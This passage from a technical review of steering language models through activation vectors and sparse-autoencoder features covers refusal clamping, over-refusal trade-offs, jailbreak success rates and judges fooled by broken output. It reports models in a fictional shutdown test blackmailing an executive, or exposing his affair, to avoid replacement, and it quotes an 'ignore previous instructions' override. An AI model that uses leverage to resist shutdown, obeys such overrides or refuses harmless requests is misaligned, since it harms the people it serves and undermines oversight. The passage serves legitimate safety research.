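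Later layers can't restore the prompt's influence. Each one normalizes its input first, so the amount it can add to the residual stream is bounded however large α is, while the residual stream carries αv to the end. The final logits therefore approach limits that don't depend on the prompt's activations h: LN(v)Wᵀ for large positive α and LN(−v)Wᵀ for large negative α, where W is now the matrix that converts the last activations into logits.

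At this point the model gives the same next-token probabilities for a question about bread as for a question about taxes. It draws every word of the answer from this same distribution, because the words already written have no influence either. Cross-entropy stops rising because further steering no longer changes the output. A safety team that subtracts a vector for a bad trait faces the same limit, with a different distribution.

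### Tests on eleven models

The eleven test models ranged from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 8B, with GPT-2, Gemma 3, Llama 2 and Mistral models in between. Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered them toward 12 concepts, including evil, joy, lying, sycophancy and mathematics. For each concept, Gemma 3 12B wrote 500 texts in the first person, as if it were the concept. The negative examples were 500 texts about the opposite concept or 500 samples the test model generated from an empty prompt.

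For the token predictions, the researchers plotted the probabilities of the eight tokens that were most likely at α = 200. Most had a peak and a few rose throughout, as the theorem requires. Choosing tokens this way favors those that remain likely under strong steering, so the number of peaks among them is more convincing. Steering in the middle and late layers produced tokens that clearly belonged to the concept, such as "murderous" and "terror" for evil, and "algebra" and "Pythagorean" for mathematics. Steering in early layers produced related tokens less often. The theory was also less successful at predicting which tokens would dominate, since the dominant tokens had the most extreme slopes at the final layer but generally not at intermediate ones.

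To measure the concept as a whole, the researchers sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at every strength and had Gemma 3 12B judge whether each of the 384 texts expressed the concept. The curves were mostly S-shaped. Taimeskhanov and colleagues describe this prediction in the appendix as partially verified, "more often true than false". The curves were cleaner for joy than for lying, and results were more erratic in early layers and in Llama 2.

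Some departures from the simplified model came from punctuation. For certain concepts and layers, the most likely next token over a range of strengths was a hyphen or a period. The completions degenerated, and fewer of them showed the concept. This can't happen in the simplified model because the steepest token always belongs to the target concept, which isn't guaranteed with a real steering vector.

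The judge caused another departure. When the researchers steered Gemma 3 1B toward evil, the curve rose, dipped and rose again. The first rise came from words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge wrongly counted as evil. A stricter judging prompt, with examples of what should not count, removed most of it. Changing the judge model had less effect. Three instruction-tuned models gave similar S-shaped curves, but a small base model was unreliable as a judge.

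The cross-entropy results were the most regular. On a million tokens of web text, every model's cross-entropy followed a U-shape around zero steering strength and leveled off at large strengths in both directions. Scores on the MMLU exam also fell as the researchers steered the models toward evil.

### Why trait scores fall when concept probability rises

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also gives evidence of a decline like the one Bas and Novak found. It compared 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models, using a judge that graded each answer 0, 1 or 2 for expressing the concept. The paper ends each method's curve at its peak concept score, which suggests that some methods scored lower when pushed further.

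One candidate explanation is that strong steering really does weaken the model's preference for the concept. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, give an account that allows for this. They suppose that training leaves activations concentrated in a limited region, and that the later layers handle activations outside it badly. Steering moves the activations toward the concept but also, eventually, out of the region. They describe the preference for the concept, in log-odds, as

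(kα + c) × D(α) + b, with D(α) = (1 + (α − α₀)²/L)^(−q)

where D measures how usable the activations still are. For large α, the first term behaves like α raised to the power 1 − 2q. If q is above ½, the preference eventually falls back toward b. If q is exactly ½, it levels off.

Xu and colleagues measured preference without generating text. They compared the probabilities that the steered model assigned to paired answers, one showing the concept and one showing its opposite. As steering strength increased, the log-odds typically rose in a straight line, bent and then flattened, although their formula can also describe a reversal. Their measure of general competence, based on the combined probability of the two answers, peaked near zero strength and then declined.

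The formula fits well, with an R² above 0.95 in most settings. But it has up to six adjustable parameters for positive strengths alone, which makes a smooth curve easy to fit. Normalization would also produce the plateau. Once the logits stop changing, the log-odds between any two fixed answers must stop changing too, whether or not the activations have left a familiar region.

A second possible explanation is that the output turns into mostly punctuation. When that happens, the concept becomes rarer in the output, even for a lenient judge. This probably accounts for some of the declines that other researchers have seen, but it was an exception in the eleven-model tests, and Bas and Novak found a decline for most of their personas.

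The difference between the judges explains more. Taimeskhanov and colleagues told their judge to accept any word linked to the concept, "even if it does not make sense". Bas and Novak's judge graded each answer against a rubric for the trait. In the worked example at α = 3, a ten-token text has a 38 percent chance of being the second target token repeated ten times. The first judge would accept that text, but it would poorly represent a trait such as extraversion.

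Under strong steering toward lying, the top words included "thieves", "absurd" and "truth", which relate to lying but don't make a lie when strung together. Since the theory defines a concept as a set of tokens, the set's total probability can approach 1 while the behavior the concept names disappears.

This is also why *AxBench* (2025) scores fluency separately. Otherwise, a model could score well with fragments that relate to the concept but make no sense to a reader.

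The largest relevant dataset comes from *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). It contains 1.4 million steered answers from three small models, covering 150 concepts and 50 prompts. A judge labeled each answer under-steered if the concept was missing, over-steered if it failed to address the prompt coherently, and successful if it showed the concept in a coherent reply. As steering strength increased, the under-steered share fell steadily, the over-steered share rose steadily, and the successful share rose and then fell. In one over-steered example, the target concept was a response containing emojis and the prompt asked what machine learning is. The model produced an endless row of emojis, which showed the concept but did not answer the question.

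These results fit the idea that concept words keep accumulating while usable answers disappear, but they don't prove it, because each answer got only one label. Incoherent text with no trace of the concept would presumably count as over-steered, so the under-steered share could fall even if the concept were becoming rarer.

Bas and Novak found that a minority of behaviors, mostly formatting, gained from stronger steering. In Fan and colleagues' data, however, surface features such as emojis and capital letters had the lowest success rates for every model and method, between 7 and 15 percent averaged over strengths. Fan and colleagues suggest that steering vectors capture surface features poorly. The results may also differ because strong steering fills a text with the feature but ruins it as an answer. Such a text would score well on the trait in Bas and Novak's study, which scored the trait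 separately from answer quality, but would fail in Fan and colleagues' study, which required both.

The best-supported explanation is that the judges counted different things, with punctuation adding to the decline in some layers. There is little evidence that the model's preference for the concept weakened in general. An easy and direct test would be to give both kinds of judge the same steered answers and check whether the rubric scores start to fall while the answers are still coherent.

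## Amplifying refusal and fairness features

The steering vectors in the last two sections came from contrasting examples of a chosen behavior. A sparse autoencoder instead produces thousands or millions of candidate directions without labels, and researchers then find out what each one does. Some of these directions affect refusal or social bias, and several groups have tried amplifying them.

### From activations to features

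A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on a language model's activations. Its encoder turns the activations x at one position into a much longer list of numbers, z, and its decoder uses z to rebuild x:

z = σ(xW_enc + b_enc)

x̂ = zW_dec + b_dec

Training chooses the weights W and b to make the reconstruction x̂ as close to x as possible while using few nonzero entries in z. The function σ sets most entries of z to zero. Each entry of z is a feature, and the matching row of W_dec is that feature's direction. Because only a few features can be active at once, many specialize in something a person can recognize, such as refusals or Western philosophy.

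To clamp feature i, researchers run the encoder, replace zᵢ with a fixed value c, and run the decoder. They usually also add back the reconstruction error, x − x̂, so that the model keeps whatever the autoencoder failed to capture. Everything except the edited feature then cancels, and the new activations are

x + (c − zᵢ)wᵢ

where wᵢ is the feature's direction. Clamping is therefore activation steering with a coefficient that changes from token to token. Suppose c is 12. In the middle of a refusal, where a refusal feature might already be at 8, clamping adds 4 units. In an algebra problem, where the feature is at zero, it adds all 12. The push is strongest where the feature has the least to do with the text.

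### One refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini

*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues, 2024) is an early, detailed account of clamping as a safety measure. The researchers trained an autoencoder with 24,576 features on activations after the sixth layer of Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model.

To find their refusal feature, they gave the model a single prompt asking how to make a Molotov cocktail and noted the 52 features active on at least two tokens of its refusal. They then clamped each one at 12 and tested the model on 250 prompts from Wild Guard, a collection of safe and unsafe requests, many of them framed as role-play or hypotheticals. Clamping feature 22373 increased refusals of unsafe prompts the most.

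The full tests also used XSTest, which pairs plainly unsafe requests with harmless ones that sound alarming, and three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. These include GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. All figures are percentages.

| Measure | No clamp | Clamp at 10 | Clamp at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe Wild Guard prompts refused | 58.3 | 90.7 | 96.0 |
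| Safe Wild Guard prompts refused | 6.0 | 40.6 | 68.4 |
| Unsafe XSTest prompts refused | 90.5 | 92.0 | 94.0 |
| Safe XSTest prompts refused | 21.6 | 36.4 | 45.6 |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8 | 58.6 | 36.0 |
| TruthfulQA accuracy | 65.0 | 60.1 | 53.8 |
| GSM8K accuracy | 82.5 | 70.0 | 35.6 |

This is a trade-off, since refusals of unsafe prompts rose at both steps while the side effects grew much faster. On Wild Guard, going from no clamp to a clamp of 10 raised refusals of unsafe prompts by 32 points and of safe prompts by 35. Going from 10 to 12 raised refusals of unsafe prompts by only 5 points and of safe prompts by 28, and it lowered accuracy by 23 points on MMLU and 34 on GSM8K. The step to 10 is worthwhile if the weight w from the first section, which compares a bad refusal to a good one, is below about 0.93. The step to 12 is worthwhile only if w is below about 0.19, even ignoring the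 lost accuracy.

Those weights assume equal numbers of safe and unsafe requests. Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests, of which 100 are unsafe. At the Wild Guard rates, raising the clamp from 10 to 12 would make the model refuse about 5 more unsafe requests and about 2,700 more harmless ones. Everyday requests are less tricky than Wild Guard's, so the increase in harmless refusals would probably be smaller, but even a tenth of it would mean refusing about 50 more harmless requests for each additional unsafe one.

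Choosing the feature with the largest effect also favored one with large side effects. With the runner-up, feature 20528, clamped at 12, the model refused 79.1 percent of unsafe Wild Guard prompts but only 19.5 percent of safe ones, and it scored 76.9 percent on GSM8K. Compared with clamping feature 22373 at 10, this lowered the refusal rate by 12 points on unsafe prompts and 21 points on safe ones. Feature 20528 is therefore preferable if wrongly refusing a safe prompt matters more than about 0.55 times as much as correctly refusing an unsafe one.

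### Different attacks need different strengths

O'Brien and colleagues also tested jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's refusals. In one test, an attacking language model began with innocent questions and escalated over as many as ten turns. Its average success rate across five topics fell from 55.9 percent without a clamp to 42.7 percent with a clamp at 10 and 32.6 percent at 12. A safety system prompt alone lowered it more, to 29.4 percent.

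The improvement varied by topic. For malware, the rate fell from 79.8 to 41.4 percent at a clamp of 10 and then barely changed. For the Molotov cocktail, most of the improvement came between clamps of 10 and 12. For vaccine misinformation, the rate fell only from 21.9 to 17.2 percent. For unequal pay, it rose from 23.7 to 27.5 percent at a clamp of 10 before falling to 17.4 percent, but with about 100 conversations per topic, that rise could easily be chance.

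Other attacks required very different strengths. Against automatically optimized strings of text added to a request, clamping features 20528 and 22373 together at 4 cut the success rate from 53.8 to 13.0 percent. MMLU fell by 3 points, and GSM8K rose slightly. Against an attacker model that kept rewriting a single request, clamping feature 22373 at 4 reduced the success rate only from 91.4 to 86.9 percent. Reducing it to 10.0 percent required a clamp of 12, which caused all the damage shown in the table above. A developer who tested only the optimized strings would choose a setting that does little against rewritten requests.

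### Wrong answers without refusals

Unsurprisingly, amplifying a refusal feature makes a model refuse too much. The lower benchmark scores are harder to explain, because O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the benchmark answers. The autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction wasn't responsible either, since the model scored 66.5 percent on MMLU and 85.7 percent on GSM8K with the autoencoder in place but no clamp.

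The clamped model answered MMLU questions badly, choosing option C far more often than any other although the correct answers are spread evenly over the four letters. Accuracy fell in every subject, including those with no sensitive content. The drop in college mathematics was small, from 35 to 30 percent, but guessing would score 25 percent, so the model lost half of its advantage over guessing. In high-school world history, accuracy fell from 81 to 27 percent, and the model lost nearly all of that advantage.

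To check whether the drop in performance was specific to safety features, the researchers amplified a feature for Western philosophy. Scores fell even further on some benchmarks. When asked how to cancel a mobile subscription, the model brought up Immanuel Kant, and it credited the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles to Alan Turing. The damage therefore seems to come from feature steering in general. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the refusal feature is entangled with other abilities, but they don't identify the mechanism.

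Braun defines entanglement geometrically: two features are entangled if their directions are not at right angles. If u and w are directions of length 1, adding a units of w changes the amount of u by

a(u · w)

which is zero only at right angles. With an overlap of 0.1, adding 12 units of one feature adds 1.2 units of the other. Some overlap is unavoidable. Phi-3 Mini's activations have 3,072 entries, so at most 3,072 directions can all be at right angles to each other, and the autoencoder has eight times that many. A strong push on one feature can slightly shift thousands of others.

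There is some direct evidence that these overlaps affect steering. According to *Look Before You Steer* (2026), features with many close neighbors reach a refusal threshold at smaller coefficients than isolated ones, because steering them also activates neighbors that promote refusal. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) tests whether statistics that take little compute can predict the damage before steering. It measures how consistent a feature's effect is across contexts and how far the disturbance spreads to other features.

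However, the size of the added vector might matter more than its direction, since any large enough addition overwhelms the original activations after normalization (see the previous section). Benchmark accuracy for random features clamped at the same value would help distinguish the two explanations, but O'Brien and colleagues don't report it.

Another of their experiments does support entanglement. They multiplied the encoder's value for feature 22373 instead of fixing it at a constant. If that value were zero on exam questions, multiplying it would change nothing. MMLU accuracy stayed at 67.7 percent with a factor of 100 but fell to 43.7 percent at 250 and 1.8 percent at 500, so the refusal feature is evidently slightly active on ordinary exam questions.

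The most successful remedy was to clamp only when a separate classifier labeled the prompt unsafe. With a clamp of 12, the model refused 85.9 percent of unsafe Wild Guard prompts and 9.1 percent of safe ones, and it scored 66.2 percent on MMLU and 84.7 percent on GSM8K. That is far better than constant clamping at 10 under almost any weighting of these scores. But the test favored this method, because the classifier came from the creators of Wild Guard and also scored the refusals. The clamp also stays off when the classifier mislabels a jailbreak as safe.

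### Pushing past the peak

O'Brien and colleagues increased the clamp further in Llama 3.1 8B. These are the results for one of the model's two refusal features, again in percent. The clamp values are not comparable with those for Phi-3 Mini.

| Clamp | Unsafe Wild Guard refused | Unsafe XSTest refused | Safe Wild Guard refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8 | 96.0 | 3.1 | 68.0 | 78.9 |
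| 1 | 66.3 | 97.0 | 4.8 | 67.1 | 80.7 |
| 2 | 73.1 | 92.5 | 7.2 | 64.8 | 71.7 |
| 3 | 81.0 | 88.5 | 12.7 | 57.6 | 6.8 |
| 4 | 88.3 | 87.0 | 31.0 | 27.8 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 91.4 | 84.5 | 56.7 | 3.7 | 0.9 |
| 8 | 87.7 | 89.5 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 0.2 |

Refusals of unsafe Wild Guard prompts peak at an amplification strength of 6 and drop at 8. At 8, the model gets almost every exam question wrong, which is much worse than guessing, so refusals probably drop because the model has broken down.

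On XSTest, refusals of plainly unsafe requests began to fall at a clamp of 2, when the model could still solve most math problems. This could be a real reversal on easy prompts, hidden by steady improvement on disguised ones. But the evidence is thin, because the fall from 97.0 to 92.5 percent is only 9 of 200 prompts, and the other refusal feature showed no similar decline at low clamps.

*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a later experiment at Alibaba, in which researchers used a similar method to find refusal features in two small Qwen3 models. They added the feature's direction, scaled by a coefficient α. Refusals of unsafe prompts rose with α, peaked at about 0.3 to 0.5, and fell to nearly zero at larger values. In the 4-billion-parameter model, steering near the peak raised refusals of unsafe XSTest prompts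 from 68.5 to 95.0 percent, but also raised refusals of safe ones from 3.2 to 51.6 percent.

The collapse could be a false reversal of the kind described in the first section, because He and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal only if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". Gibberish would therefore not count as a refusal. Steering with a random feature also brought refusals of unsafe prompts close to zero, which suggests that general damage is enough to cause the collapse.

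### Features for social bias

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) covers a wider range of features in a larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers chose 29 features related to bias and politics from the millions that an autoencoder had found, and added each feature's direction multiplied by factors from −20 to 20. Accuracy on MMLU and on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions, was highest for factors between −5 and 5 and dropped sharply beyond that. This range was similar for all 29 features.

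*Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus, 2024) describes a test in which researchers amplified a feature labeled "gender bias awareness" and asked the model to complete a sentence about a nurse. With no steering, the model gave versions with both "he" and "she". At a steering factor of 5, it used "she" and added a comment about the profession's history. At 12, it wrote about women in elementary teaching instead of completing the sentence.

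Keeping feature adjustments between −5 and 5 protected accuracy, but they sometimes affected answers outside the feature's topic. On BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, moving the gender feature from −5 to 5 raised gender bias by 10 percent and age bias by 13 percent. A feature for opposition to abortion increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6 percent, compared with only 3.9 percent for a feature about immigrants taking jobs.

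Amplifying the "bias awareness" feature more strongly raised the measured bias score, with no turning point. The label was misleading because Anthropic had labeled features by the texts that activate them, and a feature that responds to discussions of bias need not reduce bias when amplified.

Other features had the effects their labels suggest. Amplifying a feature for multiple perspectives to a factor of 5 reduced age bias by 17 percent and disability bias by 7 percent without lowering accuracy on BBQ. Amplifying a neutrality feature reduced bias across all nine categories but slightly lowered accuracy.

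Prompts had off-target effects too. When Durmus and colleagues told the model to generally support abortion rights, it chose anti-immigration answers 16.3 percent of the time, compared with 51.5 percent when they told it to generally oppose abortion. Opinions on the two issues often go together in the text models learn from, so some of the entanglement may reflect real associations between ideas, which even a perfect autoencoder would not remove.

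### Feature steering against prompting

*Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) compared prompting with Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire. A user describes a behavior, and the tool generates contrasting examples, selects features that distinguish them, and sets a value for each feature. The researchers requested 14 behaviors, such as being funny or diplomatic, from two Llama models as they reasoned through 171 MMLU questions. GPT-4o-mini rated behavior and coherence from 1 to 5.

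| Model | Method | Behavior | Coherence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | No intervention | 2.78 | 4.6 | 64.1% |
| Llama 8B | Prompt | 2.98 | 4.6 | 66.2% |
| Llama 8B | Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.2 | 46.3% |
| Llama 8B | Both | 3.86 | 2.5 | 52.9% |
| Llama 70B | No intervention | 3.09 | 4.9 | 85.5% |
| Llama 70B | Prompt | 3.11 | 4.9 | 86.9% |
| Llama 70B | Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.9 | 73.4% |
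| Llama 70B | Both | 3.33 | 4.4 | 79.0% |

Sprejer and colleagues conclude that prompting offers the best balance. Prompting did no harm, but it also achieved little. On the larger model, it raised the behavior score by only 0.02, compared with 0.48 for Auto Steer. A fair comparison would measure the damage each method does for the same change in behavior, which isn't possible here because the experiment used only Auto Steer's default strength. A gentler setting might have matched the prompt's effect with almost no damage.

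The averages also combine results for very different requests. Answers to exam questions already scored 4.9 for professionalism without intervention. When Auto Steer made the 8B model funny, coherence fell to 1.4 and accuracy to 32.2 percent.

More careful feature selection improves steering, but has not made it as effective as prompting. *Steering LLMs?* used labeled forum posts to match features to concepts and chose a separate clamp value for each feature. On AxBench, this method scored close to LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, but below prompting. The researchers call feature steering "an exercise in controlled damage" and recommend it more for research than for products.

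### Steering away from refusal

Over-refusal gives developers a reason to steer models to refuse less. Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026), steered four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters to answer harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They used steering vectors and related methods instead of autoencoder features, but their way of classifying side effects applies to both.

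They divide specificity, the degree to which an intervention changes only its target, into three kinds:

- General specificity means that fluency and unrelated abilities survive.
- Control specificity means that closely related behavior survives, which here is the refusal of harmful requests.
- Robust specificity means that the related behavior also survives under unusual conditions such as jailbreaks.

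By these standards, constant clamping of Phi-3 Mini failed on general specificity because exam scores fell, and on control specificity because the model stopped answering many harmless requests.

Goyal and Daumé's own interventions did well, but not on the jailbreak test. The table gives results for three of the five methods on Llama 3.1 8B. Llama Guard 2, a model that detects harmful content, produced the safety scores, and higher scores are safer.

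| Method | Harmless but alarming requests answered | MMLU | Safety on harmful requests | Safety with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 84% | 55% | 97% | 55% |
| Difference of means | 92% | 48% | 93% | 27% |
| Linear probe | 94% | 55% | 87% | 25% |
| Partial orthogonalization | 93% | 54% | 94% | 30% |

The linear probe steers along the weights of a classifier trained to separate answers from refusals. Partial orthogonalization first removes what the over-refusal direction shares with the direction for justified refusals. It kept ordinary safety almost intact, but safety under jailbreaks fell by 25 points. The other models lost less, between 5 and 18 points depending on the method.

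Harmful requests with a jailbreak attached produce activations similar to those of harmless requests, which may explain this result. A vector that encourages answers to harmless requests also encourages answers to jailbroken ones. Removing the vector's overlap with ordinary refusals can't prevent this, because the activations for jailbroken requests no longer resemble those for ordinary harmful requests.

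The search for a steering strength could not have revealed the problem either, because its harmful requests included no jailbreaks. Goyal and Daumé tried coefficients from 0.5 to 4 and chose the one with the largest gap between answers to harmless and harmful requests. Adding jailbreaks would give a more realistic limit on strength, but they point out that a coefficient tuned on known attacks may not work against new ones.

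## Broken output that scores as good behavior

A search for a steering strength can fail, even if it includes jailbreaks, when it counts bad behavior without checking that the answers make sense. A model that writes only gibberish would score well on a blackmail test, for example, because its answers would contain no blackmail.

An independent researcher encountered this problem in 2026 while studying Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters. The test used the fictional shutdown scenario from Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, in which the model plays an AI assistant that learns it is about to be replaced and that an executive is having an affair. In some runs the model uses the affair to blackmail the executive, and in others it writes only honest emails.

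The model blackmailed in about two thirds of runs when given the same prompt every time. The rate depends heavily on the prompt. In *Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters*, an earlier project by the same researcher, the rate was 28 percent by default, 61 percent when the system prompt permitted all strategies, and 15 percent with safety instructions.

### Removing a direction

The researcher first looked for a direction in the activations that separates runs ending in blackmail from the rest. A clear signal appeared only at the end of the model's written reasoning, where a simple classifier had about a 74 percent chance of ranking a random blackmail run above a random honest one.

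In an early experiment, subtracting this direction seemed to reduce blackmail, but a random vector of the same length reduced it just as much. In more careful tests at three layers, subtracting the direction lowered the blackmail rate only from 67 percent to between 53 and 60 percent, which could easily be chance.

The researcher then tried directional ablation, which removes a direction completely. If u is the direction scaled to length 1, the activations h at each layer become

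h − (h · u)u

and nothing remains along u. With the direction gone from all 48 layers, blackmail fell to 0 percent, but so did coherence. All 15 runs produced the same few junk tokens over and over, for about 8,000 characters, until they hit the length limit. Someone who saw only the blackmail rate would have thought the problem solved.

Removing a random direction broke the model in three of five attempts. This is odd, because a random direction normally accounts for very little of h, an average of 1/d of its squared length, where d is the number of entries in h and is in the thousands here. The researcher doesn't explain the breakage, but it suggests that ablation at every layer is unusually damaging to this model. The 0 percent is therefore no evidence that the removed direction controls blackmail.

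### Desperate versus calm

The next steering vector came from 20 pairs of sentences. Both sentences in a pair described the same situation, one in a desperate tone and one in a calm one. The researcher added the vector at layer 16. Positive coefficients made the model more "desperate" and negative ones made it calmer.

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes a similar experiment on an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which blackmailed in 22 percent of runs without steering. Steering with a "desperate" vector raised the rate, and steering with a "calm" vector lowered it. The Gemma experiment added a coherence grade and four random directions of the same length.

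| Steering | Coefficient | Blackmail | Coherent output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | −2 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Calm | −1 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| None | 0 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Desperate | +1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Desperate | +2 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Four random directions | 2 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Judged by the blackmail column alone, strong desperation and each of the four random directions would be as good a safety measure as strong calm.

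At −1, calm steering reduced blackmail from 67 to 13 percent, and every output was coherent. At −2, blackmail disappeared, but about a quarter of the outputs were broken. The fractions in the table fit 15 runs per setting, which would mean 11 coherent outputs at −2, none of them with blackmail.

At +1, 12 of the 15 outputs were coherent and 12 contained blackmail. If a broken output can't contain blackmail, all the coherent ones did, and the 80 percent blackmail rate understates the effect of desperation. At +2, only one output was coherent. The rate therefore fell from 80 percent to zero because the outputs broke down, which gives no reason to think more desperation makes the model behave better.

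Steering toward desperation damaged the text much faster than steering toward calm did. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar asymmetry. Text steered toward joy averaged 8.45 out of 10 for coherence, while text steered toward anger averaged only 2.43, and about 40 percent of the recognizable tokens in the anger text were expletives. A steering strength that is safe in one direction may therefore be far too high in the opposite direction.

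Some interventions have no strength that works without breaking output. *Selectively reducing eval awareness and murder in Gemma 3* describes steering the 27-billion-parameter version against autoencoder features for the intent to murder. No strength brought murder rates close to zero without breaking a significant share of the responses. Steering against features for evaluation awareness, the recognition that a scenario is a test, broke no responses.

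### What random directions of equal size can show

Because of normalization, adding any large enough vector ruins a model's output, whatever the vector represents. A random vector of the same length can serve as a control because it lacks the intended meaning. If it changes behavior as much as the chosen vector does, the chosen vector's meaning probably didn't cause the change.

At magnitude 2, steering in all four random directions made every output incoherent, while calm steering left 73 percent of outputs coherent. Calm steering clearly differs from random steering of the same magnitude. But the random directions provide no blackmail rate for comparison, because none of their runs produced readable text.

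The researcher ran no random directions at magnitude 1, where calm steering had its cleanest result. That control matters because a random vector had already matched the apparent success of the first direction. Desperate steering at +1 partly makes up for the missing control. It used the same vector with the sign reversed and damaged coherence more than calm steering did, but blackmail didn't fall. General disruption is therefore unlikely to explain the drop in blackmail at −1.

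Random directions do less damage in some other experiments. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) added 50 of them to the small model Qwen3-1.7B at a coefficient that made the activations about 1.6 times their normal length, and the model mostly stayed on task. In a pilot with five directions, 31 of 40 tomato soup recipes kept their structure and mentioned tomatoes or olive oil.

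Suppressing three autoencoder features together distorted the activations about as much as the random directions did, but caused a different kind of damage. The model wrote recipes with meaningless codes where the ingredients and quantities should have been. A strict detector found such codes in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 for the random directions. The random directions also did damage, reducing the variety of the vocabulary by about a third, so they are useful for comparing kinds of damage but not as a harmless baseline.

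### How much 15 runs can show

With so few runs, the true rates could be quite different from the measured ones. A common 95 percent interval for a proportion, the Wilson interval, is

[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the measured rate, n is the number of runs and z is 1.96. For 2 blackmails in 15 runs, the interval is about 4 to 38 percent.

The unsteered model blackmailed in 10 of 15 runs, which gives an interval of 42 to 85 percent for the true rate. This doesn't overlap with the interval for calm steering at −1, so that steering probably did reduce blackmail, though the size of the reduction is uncertain. Desperate steering at +1 led to blackmail in 12 of 15 runs, only two more than without steering, and its interval of 55 to 93 percent overlaps heavily with the unsteered one. At −2, none of the 11 coherent outputs contained blackmail, but the true rate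 could still be as high as 26 percent.

The experiment also covers only one model, one scenario and one pair of emotions. *Gemotions*, a hobbyist replication on the larger Gemma 4 31B, found the same order but a much smaller effect. Blackmail rates were 82 percent with calm steering, 86 percent without steering and 89 percent with desperate steering. The replication used only one, gentle steering strength, so stronger steering might have had a larger effect.

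The Gemma 3 researcher was about 80 percent confident that the steering effect is real, but only about 50 percent confident that the emotional tone causes it. The desperate direction overlaps heavily with the direction that had failed to change blackmail behavior (cosine similarity of about 0.75), so the success might instead come from steering at a different layer and strength.

### When a coherence check isn't enough

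A score can drop misleadingly even when the text is readable. In Anthropic's experiments on Claude, moderate steering toward anger increased blackmail. At high strengths, the model stopped using the affair as leverage and instead revealed it to the entire company. This lowers the blackmail rate, but revealing the affair is also harmful. These answers would pass a coherence check, so testers also need to look at what the model did instead of blackmail.

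Coherence checks can also miss broken text. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested a common rule that flags answers that have fewer than 20 characters, repeat a word at least six times in a row, or contain 21 identical characters in a row. The rule catches a model that keeps repeating one word but not one that keeps repeating a whole sentence.

They amplified a Qwen feature labeled as an AI self-disclaimer, such as "As an AI, I don't have feelings." At a coefficient of 500, the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from about 88 to 34 percent, and the model wrote like a contemplative philosopher. The rule flagged none of the 96 answers. But only 12 passed a stricter test, which required a varied vocabulary and no repeated five-word sequence, compared with 89 without steering. The few intact answers show that another style can replace disclaimers in readable text, but most of the answers were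 damaged.

A feature for metaphysical questions gave a plainer case. At a coefficient of 1,000, 88.9 percent of answers were word loops or jumbled tokens. The share of answers using philosophical vocabulary, which had risen at lower coefficients, fell to 1.4 percent at that setting, so the broken output looked like a reversal of the feature's effect.

### Obeying the system prompt

Automatic checkers of instruction-following have the same weakness. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tried to make Llama 3.1 8B follow the system prompt when a user's instruction contradicts it. Attackers exploit such conflicts, for example by telling a model to ignore its previous instructions. Of the eight models tested, Llama 3.1 8B obeyed the system prompt least often, in 10 percent of conflicts.

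In an earlier attempt, Zeng (2025) found that steering made a model follow instructions more, regardless of who gave them. Balp-Straffon and colleagues therefore used pairs of incompatible instructions and counted an answer as a success only if it satisfied the system's instruction and not the user's.

Their steering tests covered four conflicts:

- JSON (a structured data format) or plain English
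- bulleted or numbered lists
- past or present tense
- starting with "Hello" or "Greetings"

Each instruction was the system's in some prompts and the user's in others, which made eight groups of 96 answers, or 768 per steering setting.

One steering vector came from a single classifier trained on the conflicts together. At one setting, the checkers counted 27.6 percent of answers as successes, about twice the 13.2 percent of genuine successes without steering. However, 98.3 percent of the answers were repetition loops. Only about 13 answers were not loops, so at least 94 percent of the roughly 212 counted successes were loops.

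A loop can pass because some checkers only test whether something is absent. The tense checker mainly counts past-tense verbs and treats text without them as present tense, so a model that keeps repeating one noun is scored as following an instruction to write in the present tense.

Balp-Straffon and colleagues responded with a stricter measure. A set of rules labels the quality of every answer, and only genuine answers count:

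genuine compliance = genuine answers that follow the system / all genuine answers

Their best vector still worked by this measure. It was the average of four classifier directions, one for each conflict, and they added it at layer 12.

| Coefficient | Genuine compliance |
|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2% |
| 5 | 39.5% |
| 6 | 45.6% |
| 7 | 53.0% |

Compliance leveled off after 7, and repetition became severe at 10. A vector from another method separated the two outcomes best, but it reached only 15.6 percent and caused refusals and repetition. Balp-Straffon and colleagues give a raw score only for the setting with 98.3 percent loops, so it's unclear how much the stricter measure changed the curve for their best vector.

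Genuine compliance can also mislead, because the number of genuine answers changes with the strength of the intervention. If only 20 of 768 answers are genuine and 15 of those follow the system, genuine compliance is 75 percent, even though only 2 percent of requests received a usable, obedient answer.

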